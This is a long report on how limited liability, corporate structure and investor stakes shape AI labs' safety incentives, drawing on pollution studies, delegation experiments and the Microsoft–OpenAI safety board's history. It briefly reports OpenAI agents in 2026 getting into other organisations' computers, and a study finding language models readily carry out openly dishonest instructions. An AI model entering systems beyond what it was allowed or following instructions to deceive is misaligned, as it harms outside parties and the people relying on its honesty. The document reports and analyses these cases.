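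Hansmann and Kraakman also opposed more limited reforms. If parent companies were liable only for subsidiaries they wholly owned, they could avoid liability by selling 5% of the shares. If the threshold were half the shares, they could hold 49% and still control the subsidiary. Amazon and Google hold non-voting minority stakes in Anthropic that would fall well below both thresholds.

Defenders of limited liability say it reassures investors because, as *Incorporating Responsibility* puts it, people can buy a single share without risking their life savings. Hansmann and Kraakman replied that companies had raised money without this protection before. California made shareholders liable for their share of a company's debts from 1849 to 1931, apparently without crippling its industry. That history only partly supports their argument, because they accept that very large tort claims were rare at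 the time.

The law professors Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest raised more practical objections in 1992. Alexander doubted that a court in one US state could collect from shareholders scattered across the others. Grundfest thought international capital markets would defeat the rule, because risky shares could end up with investors abroad, where a US judgment might be hard to enforce. Hansmann and Kraakman had already conceded that foreign companies posed a serious problem, and had suggested requiring them to carry enough insurance or post a bond before doing hazardous business in the United States.

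Counting bankruptcies understates how much harm companies leave unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a company with $3 billion that causes $10 billion of damage. Its victims might settle for $2.5 billion because they could never collect more than $3 billion, and the company would survive with most of the harm unpaid. Another objection, that the problem is mostly imaginary because large companies rarely leave their victims unpaid, may still hold for many industries.

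*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" but objects that the proportional rule could take thousands of lawsuits to enforce. LoPucki would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, even if they owned no shares. This rule could cover a backer whose power comes from contracts, and could usually be enforced in a single lawsuit. But because it depends on control that someone actually used, not on the capacity to control, it might again give backers a reason to stay out of the company's decisions. A rule based on capacity would instead encourage them to avoid acquiring power in the first place.

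### Which AI companies fit the model

Small AI companies fit Shavell's model well. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because the providers are often young companies with little money that could owe far more than their assets are worth. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. The company behind Mina, with revenue of $8 million, is in a similar position. Character.AI was too before its bankruptcy, at least if it had faced a very large verdict.

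In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The same liability could plausibly bankrupt many startups. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which he thinks might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the research.

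His figures are out of date. He put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, roughly half of what the company expected to keep from its share sales in November 2026. In the testing example, taking care is financially worthwhile for any lab with more than $4 billion to lose, so Anthropic would have ample reason to do it.

A lab's market value can overstate what it could pay victims, however. Much of that value lies in its staff, who can leave, and in technology that might be hard to sell after a disaster. Anthropic also has huge spending commitments to its suppliers. It could probably pay for a $10 billion harm, but a $200 billion one might well bankrupt it, and unpaid suppliers could then compete with victims for the remaining assets.

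Corporate structure also affects spending on safety, because W in the model is the wealth that a court can reach. A trillion-dollar group that puts a risky product in a subsidiary with $100 million may have the incentives of a company with $100 million, unless a court makes the parent pay or the parent expects to rescue its subsidiary. A similar problem can arise without common ownership. If a rich lab's model reaches the public through a poor app company, and the law holds only the app company liable, the lab's wealth does not give either company more incentive to take care.

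### Reputation, insurance and the backer's stake

Shavell's model leaves out some important reasons to be careful. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets, so its owners may spend more on safety than the model predicts. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric showing that this depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the company. If that is a lawsuit, the company may take even more care than a rich company would. But if, like many AI startups, it is more likely to fail because it loses money every month, spending on safety brings failure closer, and it may take even less care than the model predicts.

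Reputation protects people best when those at risk are customers, who can leave. If Mina gives bad advice, parents may cancel their subscriptions, so the app company has a reason to prevent bad advice even if it could never pay a large judgment. Reputation gives weaker protection to people who never chose the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model. It is also weaker for a white-label model, since parents who have never heard of Heron can't blame its lab for a bad answer. A major accident could damage every AI company's reputation, but each company suffers only part of the damage and so has too little reason to prevent the accident.

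Insurance can give a poor company better incentives, because the premium turns a possible future loss into a cost it must pay now. In the testing example, full cover would cost about $100 million without the tests and $50 million with them, before the insurer's costs and profit. The lab would save $50 million on its premium by spending $20 million on the tests. But a lab with $100 million would not buy that policy voluntarily, since nearly all of the premium would cover damages it could never have paid. Governments would have to require it, and some small companies could not afford it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can see how careful a company is, but reduces it when they can't. Insurers might find it easy to check whether a lab ran a test, but much harder to judge whether the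 test was good.

A backer could also lose its stake. In the supervision example, the control test raised the backer's expected liability by $25 million, and supervision cost another $20 million. If an accident would make its shares worthless, halving the risk would be worth $45 million to a backer with a $9 billion stake, enough to cover both costs. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are so large that supervision could be worthwhile even if an accident reduced their value by only a tenth.

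The same stake can also give a backer a reason to hurry a launch. For a backer with $150 billion of shares, a launch that raised the lab's value by 0.1% would be worth $150 million, while halving a 1% risk of losing a tenth of those shares would be worth $75 million. A large firm that has only licensed a lab's technology, as Google had with Character.AI after their 2024 deal, has no stake to protect.

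Trout concluded, to his surprise, that a lack of money to pay damages was not the main problem with the leading AI companies' incentives. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is a guess about two people, but his other reasons are stronger. Labs are racing for customers, and safety research is expensive at the start, while competitors can copy it and get much of the benefit. Making a backer liable would not remove either problem, though it could give the backer a reason to resist the pressure to hurry.

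### Harms that no company could pay for

A large enough catastrophe would leave any company judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. No lab could pay that much, even with its backer's help.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters like this, where compensation would not be feasible. A lab could never pay for such a disaster afterwards, so Weil would have courts charge for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose skipping a test creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and also a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds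 $10 million of expected harm that nobody would ever pay. A court could correct this by adding $1 billion to the damages if the smaller accident happened, because a 1% chance of paying $1 billion also costs $10 million on average. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

A lab with $100 million couldn't pay that $1 billion either. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that Weil would require liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. He also favors strict liability, even though negligence gives a poor company a stronger incentive to be careful in Shavell's model. That result depends on courts being able to identify the right precautions. If nobody can prove what a lab should have done differently, a negligence rule may not make it pay at all.

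Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals most directly with the central problem, in reply to scholars who see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulators act.

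The most serious difficulty is that a lab could respond to punitive damages by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophe. For example, a filter that stops Mina from giving dangerous chemistry advice might do nothing to stop someone from stealing Heron's weights and using the model to design a weapon. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely.

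## Evidence from other industries and from experiments on delegation

In theory, an owner or lender that will never have to pay for a company's accidents has too little reason to prevent them. Frontier labs are too few and too new for a good statistical test of this theory. Economists have tested it on polluting factories instead, because US courts and Congress changed who had to pay for toxic waste in some regions and not in others. Some evidence also comes from airlines that fly under other airlines' names, and from laboratory games in which people can leave a selfish choice to somebody else.

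### Factories and their parent companies

Before the Supreme Court decided *Bestfoods* in June 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up its subsidiary's waste. Some held a parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary, and others only if it had used that power. The rest generally required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. *Bestfoods* rejected the first two tests, so it gave parents new protection in regions where courts had used them and changed little elsewhere.

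Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, asked whether factories polluted more once their parents had this protection. They compared changes at plants in the affected regions with changes at plants elsewhere, including plants with the same parent. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They focused on waste released into the ground, for example in landfills, because the cleanup law mainly targets it.

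They report that ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% in the five years after the decision. Plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing their production processes, such as by modifying equipment. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production doesn't explain the added pollution. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries that paid their suppliers late, which were probably the least able to pay for a cleanup. Pollution didn't rise at plants without a parent company, which makes a regional economic change a less likely explanation.

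The pollution figure is less reliable than it looks. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to 1,000 pounds counts about ten times as much as a plant that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds, although the second plant adds ten times as much waste. The 5% to 9% increase is relative to the average of these logs, so it does not mean that factories released 5% to 9% more pounds of waste.

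Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and count-like) data in finance*, reran the simplest version of the analysis on the same data. They used Poisson regression, which models the amount of waste without adding anything to the zeros. They estimated a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error from a fall of roughly 27% to a rise of 25%. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original finding, but it means the finding depends heavily on the statistical method.

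The result on production processes avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a plant made a change. That makes it the better evidence that parent companies with less to lose spent less on prevention. It is unclear how much extra waste followed.

The study also provides some evidence on whether a control test discourages oversight. If parents had been staying out of their subsidiaries' safety work to avoid "actual control", abolishing that test should have done less damage than abolishing the test based on power alone, because it would also have removed a reason to stay away. The estimated effects were similar in both groups of regions. This is weak evidence that the control test had not kept many parents away, since it relies on the same disputed pollution measure.

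### Lenders that could influence a polluter

A lender usually has no votes, but it can refuse further credit or attach conditions to it. In 1990 a federal appeals court decided that this kind of power could be enough to make a lender pay for a cleanup. The lender in that case, Fleet Factors, had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia. After the company went bankrupt, Fleet had contractors sell or remove much of the equipment. According to Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability*, the contractors left behind more than 700 drums, allegedly of toxic chemicals, and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent nearly half a million dollars dealing with the site and sued Fleet.

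The law protected lenders that did not participate in a polluter's management. According to *Environmental Management and the Financial Community*, the court held that a lender could lose this protection if it took part in the borrower's financial management enough to show a capacity to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste. Another appeals court declined to follow that reading the same year. Banks were alarmed, and in 1991 the EPA proposed a rule to reassure them. Congress settled the matter with an act that became law on September 30, 1996, according to WilmerHale's *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability*. After that, a lender no longer lost its protection just for having the capacity to influence the borrower.

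Economists had disagreed about the effects of lender liability, which might make lenders watch their borrowers more closely but might also make loans more expensive, leaving borrowers with less money for safety. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, tested these effects by comparing factories in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where the Fleet Factors ruling applied, with factories elsewhere, before and after the 1996 act. The study combined EPA records with confidential census data on employment and production.

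After lenders there became less exposed to liability, the region's factories increased their on-site pollution by 13.7% relative to factories elsewhere. They were also 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once and made about 37% fewer process changes to reduce pollution. Employment rose by about 2%, while production did not change measurably. Air pollution not covered by the cleanup law stayed about the same, which supports the view that the change in the law caused the increase in pollution.

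These results suggest that lenders had been pressing borrowers to be careful, and stopped when they had less to lose. Bellon lacked good data on the factories' loans and could not observe this pressure directly. Bellon inferred it because the effects were largest for heavily indebted firms, firms closer to bankruptcy and highly toxic chemicals. The other main weakness is that the affected region was only three states, so another change there after 1996 could have distorted the results. Bellon checked 12 measures of the states' economies, taxes and public finances and found no unusual change after the act.

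### Moving hazardous work into small firms

A large company can also reduce its liability by leaving dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether companies did this when workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. By the time workers make claims, a small firm that did the work may have closed or have too little money to pay.

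Changes to US liability rules in the early 1970s made such claims a bigger threat. Ringleb and Wiggins compared how quickly small companies entered industries with different levels of hazard. They estimated that the incentive to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

That is a large effect, but Ringleb and Wiggins inferred the motive from a pattern across industries. They did not track particular companies handing over dangerous tasks, and small firms might have entered these industries for other reasons, such as cheaper labor or new technology. A count of firms also can't show whether more people fell ill. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded fairly cautiously that divestiture "may be a significant problem".

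Later evidence is more mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared unintended pollution releases in US states with and without strict liability for polluters. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, after accounting for the possibility that states had adopted the rule because of their pollution problems. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but their number had not necessarily grown. If so, stricter liability can reduce overall harm even when some firms escape part of that liability.

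Large groups can also keep the dangerous work but put it in a subsidiary. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 US businesses in the 67 largest American chemical groups. The word "hide" is too strong for such data, because a group may put a factory in a subsidiary for tax reasons, to keep separate accounts, or because it bought the factory from another company. The location of the pollution is therefore weak evidence of the group's motives, though it is useful evidence of who would have to pay for the pollution.

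### Regional airlines under major airlines' names

In the United States, a passenger may buy a ticket from one airline and fly on another. Regional airlines operate flights under names such as American Eagle and United Express. The major airline typically sets the schedule, sells the tickets and pays the regional airline to fly. The regional airline employs the pilots and answers to the Federal Aviation Administration for the safety of the flight. As with a white-label AI model, customers are more familiar with the brand than with the company that does the technical work.

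On February 12, 2009, a Continental Connection flight from Newark crashed near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Continental had sold the tickets, but a regional company, Colgan Air, operated the flight. Federal investigators concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning, and they criticized Colgan's procedures for managing airspeed in icy conditions. Families sued both companies, but because of settlements, courts largely did not test whether Continental was responsible.

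Ticket sellers already had to disclose when another airline would operate a flight. In 2010 Congress also required websites to name the operating airline on the first page of search results. The same law led to a rule that most new airline first officers need 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so that rule would not have disqualified either of them.

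The accident record cited after the Colgan crash does not settle whether the arrangement is dangerous. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general told Congress that the last six fatal US airline accidents had all involved regional carriers, which flew about half of domestic flights. If regional and major airlines had been equally safe per flight, the chance that all six would involve regional carriers would have been about 1.6%. But people noticed the run only after it had happened, so this figure makes it look more unusual than it was. The count also left out a 2005 accident in which a jet flown by Southwest, a major airline, slid off a runway in Chicago and killed a child in a car.

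Even a real difference in safety would not show that separate brands caused it, because regional airlines also used smaller aircraft, often had less experienced pilots, and flew shorter routes with more takeoffs and landings per mile. A fair test would compare similar flights that differed only in whether the major airline operated them itself. The Colgan case is better evidence about disclosure. Passengers who are told which airline operates a flight can choose another, but they cannot judge from the name how well that airline trains its pilots.

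### Experiments on delegation and blame

Researchers can rarely tell from industry data why a company delegated something. In an experiment, they can remove the ordinary reasons, such as expertise or cost, and see whether people still delegate.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to make those decisions. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants could hire an agent who shared little, so they never had to order one to be selfish.

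In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher measured who gets blamed when someone delegates a choice. They gave each group of four students in Zurich 20 points to divide. One member, the decider, could choose a fair split of five points each or a selfish one that gave the decider and a deputy nine points each and the other two one point each. The decider could also leave the choice to the deputy. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs (about $2.40), so the selfish split earned the decider an extra 12 francs.

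In some versions, one of the two potential losers could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. When a deputy made the selfish choice, the losers took points mainly from the deputy and very few from the decider who had delegated. Deciders delegated three times as often when punishment was possible as when it wasn't. Each of these two versions had only about 35 deciders, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

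Delegating was attractive because it was the most profitable choice in the experiment. About 40% of deputies chose the selfish split, so a decider who delegated could expect an average of 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with five for choosing fairly. Choosing selfishly in person earned nine points before punishment, but less than delegating once the punishment averaged more than about 2.4 points.

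In variations on the experiment, deciders could shift some blame to the roll of a die, though less than to a person. The losers blamed the decider slightly more when the only options were to choose fairly or delegate, which made delegating the less kind option. In a version with 96 participants and ten rounds, the losers did not punish delegation more as they gained experience, and deciders delegated more often as the rounds went on.

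Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found that even a passive intermediary can reduce blame. In one experiment, a participant could divide $10 with a poorer recipient directly, or take money from an intermediary who then had to divide what was left. An observer punished the participant less for taking all $10 from the intermediary than for keeping all $10 directly, although the recipient got nothing in both cases. The observer could punish only the participant who took the money, so none of the punishment shifted to the intermediary. One weakness is that participants played all four roles in turn, and their earlier roles might have affected how they punished.

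This resembles the payout to Character.AI's shareholders. The experiment suggests that the public may blame the shareholders less than if they had refused to pay victims directly.

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), by Neeru Paharia and colleagues, used a fictional case closer to a licensing deal. Some people read about a drug company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that it had sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the drug company more harshly for raising the price itself, even though patients paid more after the sale. But people who compared the two versions judged the sale more harshly. Indirect harm seems to escape blame partly because people do not think about the alternative. The participants were giving opinions about a story and had nothing at stake.

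Other experiments suggest that people do not always delegate in order to be selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave recipients less than agents did. The greediest people may prefer to decide for themselves so that they can be sure of getting the money. In an experiment by Szymczak (2026), agents could give money to a third party or take it away. The people who hired them set targets that respected ethical limits, yet on average the agents took money from the third party. Delegation can therefore lead to harm that the person delegating did not ask for.

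Delegating to AI may make dishonesty easier too. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than a fifth stayed honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. In other experiments in the paper, language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out openly dishonest instructions.

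### How well the results carry over to AI companies

Each body of evidence resembles a different AI arrangement, and none of them resembles all of them.

| Evidence | Closest AI arrangement | Most important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Parent companies and factories | SpaceX's ownership of xAI | SpaceX is far richer than most of the parents in the study |
| Lenders and factories | Amazon's loans to Anthropic | Backers also profit if the lab grows, while a lender only gets its money back with interest |
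| Small firms in hazardous work | A small app company that sells a lab's model | A faulty model can harm people within days, not decades |
| Regional airlines | Siri running on a Gemini model | Airlines share detailed federal safety standards |
| Blame experiments | Public reactions to any of these deals | Courts decide liability after hearing evidence |

The factory studies apply best to small companies. Akey and Appel found effects mainly at subsidiaries in poor financial health, which suggests that limited liability matters much more for the maker of Mina than for Anthropic. But wealthy companies can also leave claims unpaid. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, and both went bankrupt and paid only a fraction.

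Public scrutiny may help less than expected. In the same study, the estimated increase in pollution was nearly three times as large among plants with publicly traded parents, even though they must disclose more about themselves. The researchers thought executives' pay might explain this, since the effects were concentrated in companies whose managers gained most from risk. AI companies also pay their executives and staff largely in shares. But waste in a landfill can go unnoticed for years, whereas users can post a chatbot's worst answers online within minutes.

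The lenders in Bellon's study are the closest match for a backer without votes, because they also have to rely on contracts and a company's need for money. The study suggests that making such a backer liable could lead it to demand more care. The effect was strongest when borrowers could not easily find other credit, so it might be weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic now that each has several large suppliers and investors. A backer might also find it harder than a bank would to know what to demand, since a model's safety tests are harder to judge than repairs to a leaking tank.

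The evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins applies less well to AI. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a large lab cannot pass that work to many small contractors. It could leave the riskiest uses of a finished model to small app companies, which cost much less to start. But the lab would still keep the model and much of the profit, so it would remain an obvious defendant if lawyers could connect the harm to the model's training.

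The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes delegate to avoid blame, and that this can work. It is hard to infer from them how well it works for a trillion-dollar company, because the participants played for a few dollars and had no lawyers, reputations or regulators to consider. The effect may also depend on what people know about the backer. When reporters set out what a backer knew and what it could have done itself, readers can make the comparison that reversed people's judgments in the drug-price study, but users who have never heard of the backer cannot.

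The experiment with AI agents suggests a different risk for partnerships. A revenue target like the one in Google's funding offer to Anthropic also sets a goal without specifying how to reach it, so a lab might cut corners without its backer asking it to. But unlike a machine in a die-roll game, the lab's managers can refuse, renegotiate the target or find another investor.

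## The safety record of AI partnerships

Evidence from factories and laboratory games can suggest how a backer might affect a lab, but AI partnerships also have their own safety record, starting with Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019. It includes a joint safety board, several disputed launches and, in 2026, a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into other organizations' computers. The more careful partner was sometimes the backer and sometimes the lab.

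### The joint safety board at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models together through a body called the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft told the British government in an October 2023 account of its safety policies that the board's processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would presumably include building it into a product such as Bing. Staff documented for the board how they had looked for risks, for instance by deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, and how they had measured and reduced them. The board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft also did its own later review of the model inside each product, where it could add further safeguards and test whether they worked.

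The design was sensible because the lab knew the model best and the backer knew the product. But it depended on each company bringing its plans to the board, and Microsoft apparently did not do so in 2022.

That year Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft never got the board's approval for the test. He said the board learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. In his experience, safety procedures like this one rarely slowed anything down.

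Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this at the time. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms in a statement to the newspaper.

Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to the investigation, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Indian users without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it.

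Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence, because the company had strong reasons not to give it. Kokotajlo's claim about how the board reacted is weaker, since it rests mainly on his word. It is also unclear how many people saw the model's answers or whether anyone was harmed. Even so, Microsoft could evidently give the public access to an unreleased model without approval from the board set up to give it. Semafor pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the tests in India or what it had learned from them. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

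In another case, the attempt to avoid the board allegedly came from the lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*, Peters reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No." According to the website Tokenfeed, she contacted OpenAI's general counsel and then made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. This is one person's account of a conversation, and the jury decided the case on other grounds. If she is right, the board was an obstacle, at least when a senior executive insisted on its review.

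It is unclear from the public record whether the board still exists. Other arrangements now cover parts of its job. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the final say on new models, and Microsoft has its own safety framework. Fortune (2024) reported that when Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, OpenAI promised regular meetings with its partners and investors, partly to collaborate more closely on safety and security. An investor can learn about a risk at such a meeting, but the lab does not need the investor's approval to go ahead.

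### Which partner was more cautious

The joint board's history can be set beside other launches on which two companies, or people within one company, reportedly disagreed.

| Episode | Who pressed ahead | Who urged caution |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 2021 | Two Google engineers, allegedly | Google |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft | OpenAI, reportedly |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Microsoft | OpenAI, reportedly |
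| Board review of a new GPT model | Altman, by Murati's account | Murati |
| Grok 4 on Microsoft's cloud, 2025 | xAI | Microsoft |

The last case is the clearest example of a host acting as an extra check. Microsoft usually offered OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud soon after their launch. TechStory reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft took much longer to offer xAI's Grok 4 because the Grok chatbot had posted pro-Hitler statements on X days before the launch. Microsoft first put the model through extensive safety checks. It may have found it easier to be strict with xAI than with OpenAI, in which it owned a large stake, but Grok's public failure is enough to explain the delay.

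In all five cases, the company that pressed ahead was the one whose own product was waiting to launch. Bing was Microsoft's product, so Microsoft was in a hurry and OpenAI was not. Microsoft was only the reseller of Grok 4, and there it was the one that waited. This suggests that a partner is most useful as a check when the launch matters less to it than to the other company. But five cases are very few, and they are known mostly because a journalist or a lawyer found something wrong, whereas joint reviews that go smoothly are not reported.

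An investor's contract can also weaken a safety promise long before a model launches. OpenAI promised in its charter's "merge and assist" clause to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that rival instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, made this clause his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, which *The New Yorker* obtained and Tech Brew summarizes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

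A veto made commercial sense for Microsoft, whose money might otherwise have helped a competitor. But it also gave Microsoft some control over whether OpenAI kept its promise, and Microsoft stood to lose if it did. Amodei's account should be treated with some caution because he now leads one of OpenAI's main rivals, and there is no sign that Microsoft ever had occasion to use the veto. Still, this is the most direct evidence that an investor's terms extended to one of a lab's safety commitments.

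Other pressure comes from customers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that customers regularly ask for the latest models "as quickly as possible after they're released", and it promises that Bedrock delivers this. A lab with no partner would get the same requests. Labs can also hurry on their own. The Adams estate alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite shortened testing, but OpenAI's own leaders set the launch date, according to people who spoke to reporters for a Sun Journal article.

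### Backers' own safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for finding dangerous abilities in its most capable models and deciding what to do about them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists frameworks from all six of its members, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All three also sell models that other companies trained, so it matters whether their frameworks cover those models.

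| Firm | Key wording or practice | Does it cover a partner's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Safeguards apply when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses a threshold | Apparently not |
| Microsoft | Wider program covers models "developed and deployed by Microsoft" | Unclear |
| Google | Has published results for its own Gemini models | Apparently not |

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the clearest of the three. It sets thresholds for abilities that could severely harm the public, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. If an Amazon model crosses one in testing, "the development team" must apply safeguards. A cloud business that resells Claude has no development team for Claude, which suggests that this requirement covers only Amazon's own models. Amazon's practice is consistent with that reading. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety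 Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested one of Amazon's own models, following an earlier report on another, Premier.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is part of a broader program for all models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft", but it is unclear whether a model must meet both conditions. If it must, GPT-6.2 on Azure falls outside the program because OpenAI developed it. If one condition is enough, the program covers GPT-6.2 on Azure, provided that renting out a model counts as deploying it.

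Microsoft's conduct supports the broader reading. It reviewed OpenAI's models again inside its own products, turned on a safety filter by default for Meta's Llama 2 models on its cloud, and held back Grok 4. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* that Microsoft has also reorganized its internal standard around models, platform services and applications. Rules for platform services could apply to a hosted model, whoever trained it. By contrast, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft code Microsoft's AI division published in September 2026 is meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027.

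There is a reasonable case for leaving partners' models out of a cloud company's safety program. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own frameworks and can test a model during training, long before a cloud company receives it. A second full set of tests might cost a lot and find little. The case is weaker if the cloud company changes the model. If Microsoft used its license to retrain an OpenAI model, OpenAI's test results would no longer describe the version Microsoft was selling. Microsoft would then be developing the model as well as deploying it, so its program should cover the new version even if the program applies only to models Microsoft develops.

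Wider coverage would also achieve little if the frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published commitments against a set of criteria. On risk governance, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for decisions about risk, the median score was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would have scored 75%. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

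### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust

Both leading labs have a body that is supposed to keep investors from controlling them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and its Safety and Security Committee, led by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, decides whether OpenAI may release a new model. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), describes the committee as having the final say, including over the Astra model released that September. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

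This power is stronger than any Microsoft has publicly had over OpenAI's releases. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the committee uses it, because a company may never announce a model it holds back. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's agent incidents by the time of that report, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

Critics doubt that the Foundation is independent enough. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business it is meant to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline for adding a second separate director. The site also objects that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years and removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement.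 The site was set up to criticize OpenAI, so its choice of facts is one-sided, but the overlap between the boards is a real weakness. A director who has approved a sales forecast for the business may find it hard to vote, for the nonprofit, to delay the product that the forecast depends on.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could significantly reduce that risk if it "rises to the occasion", and said that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by behavior and results they could verify themselves.

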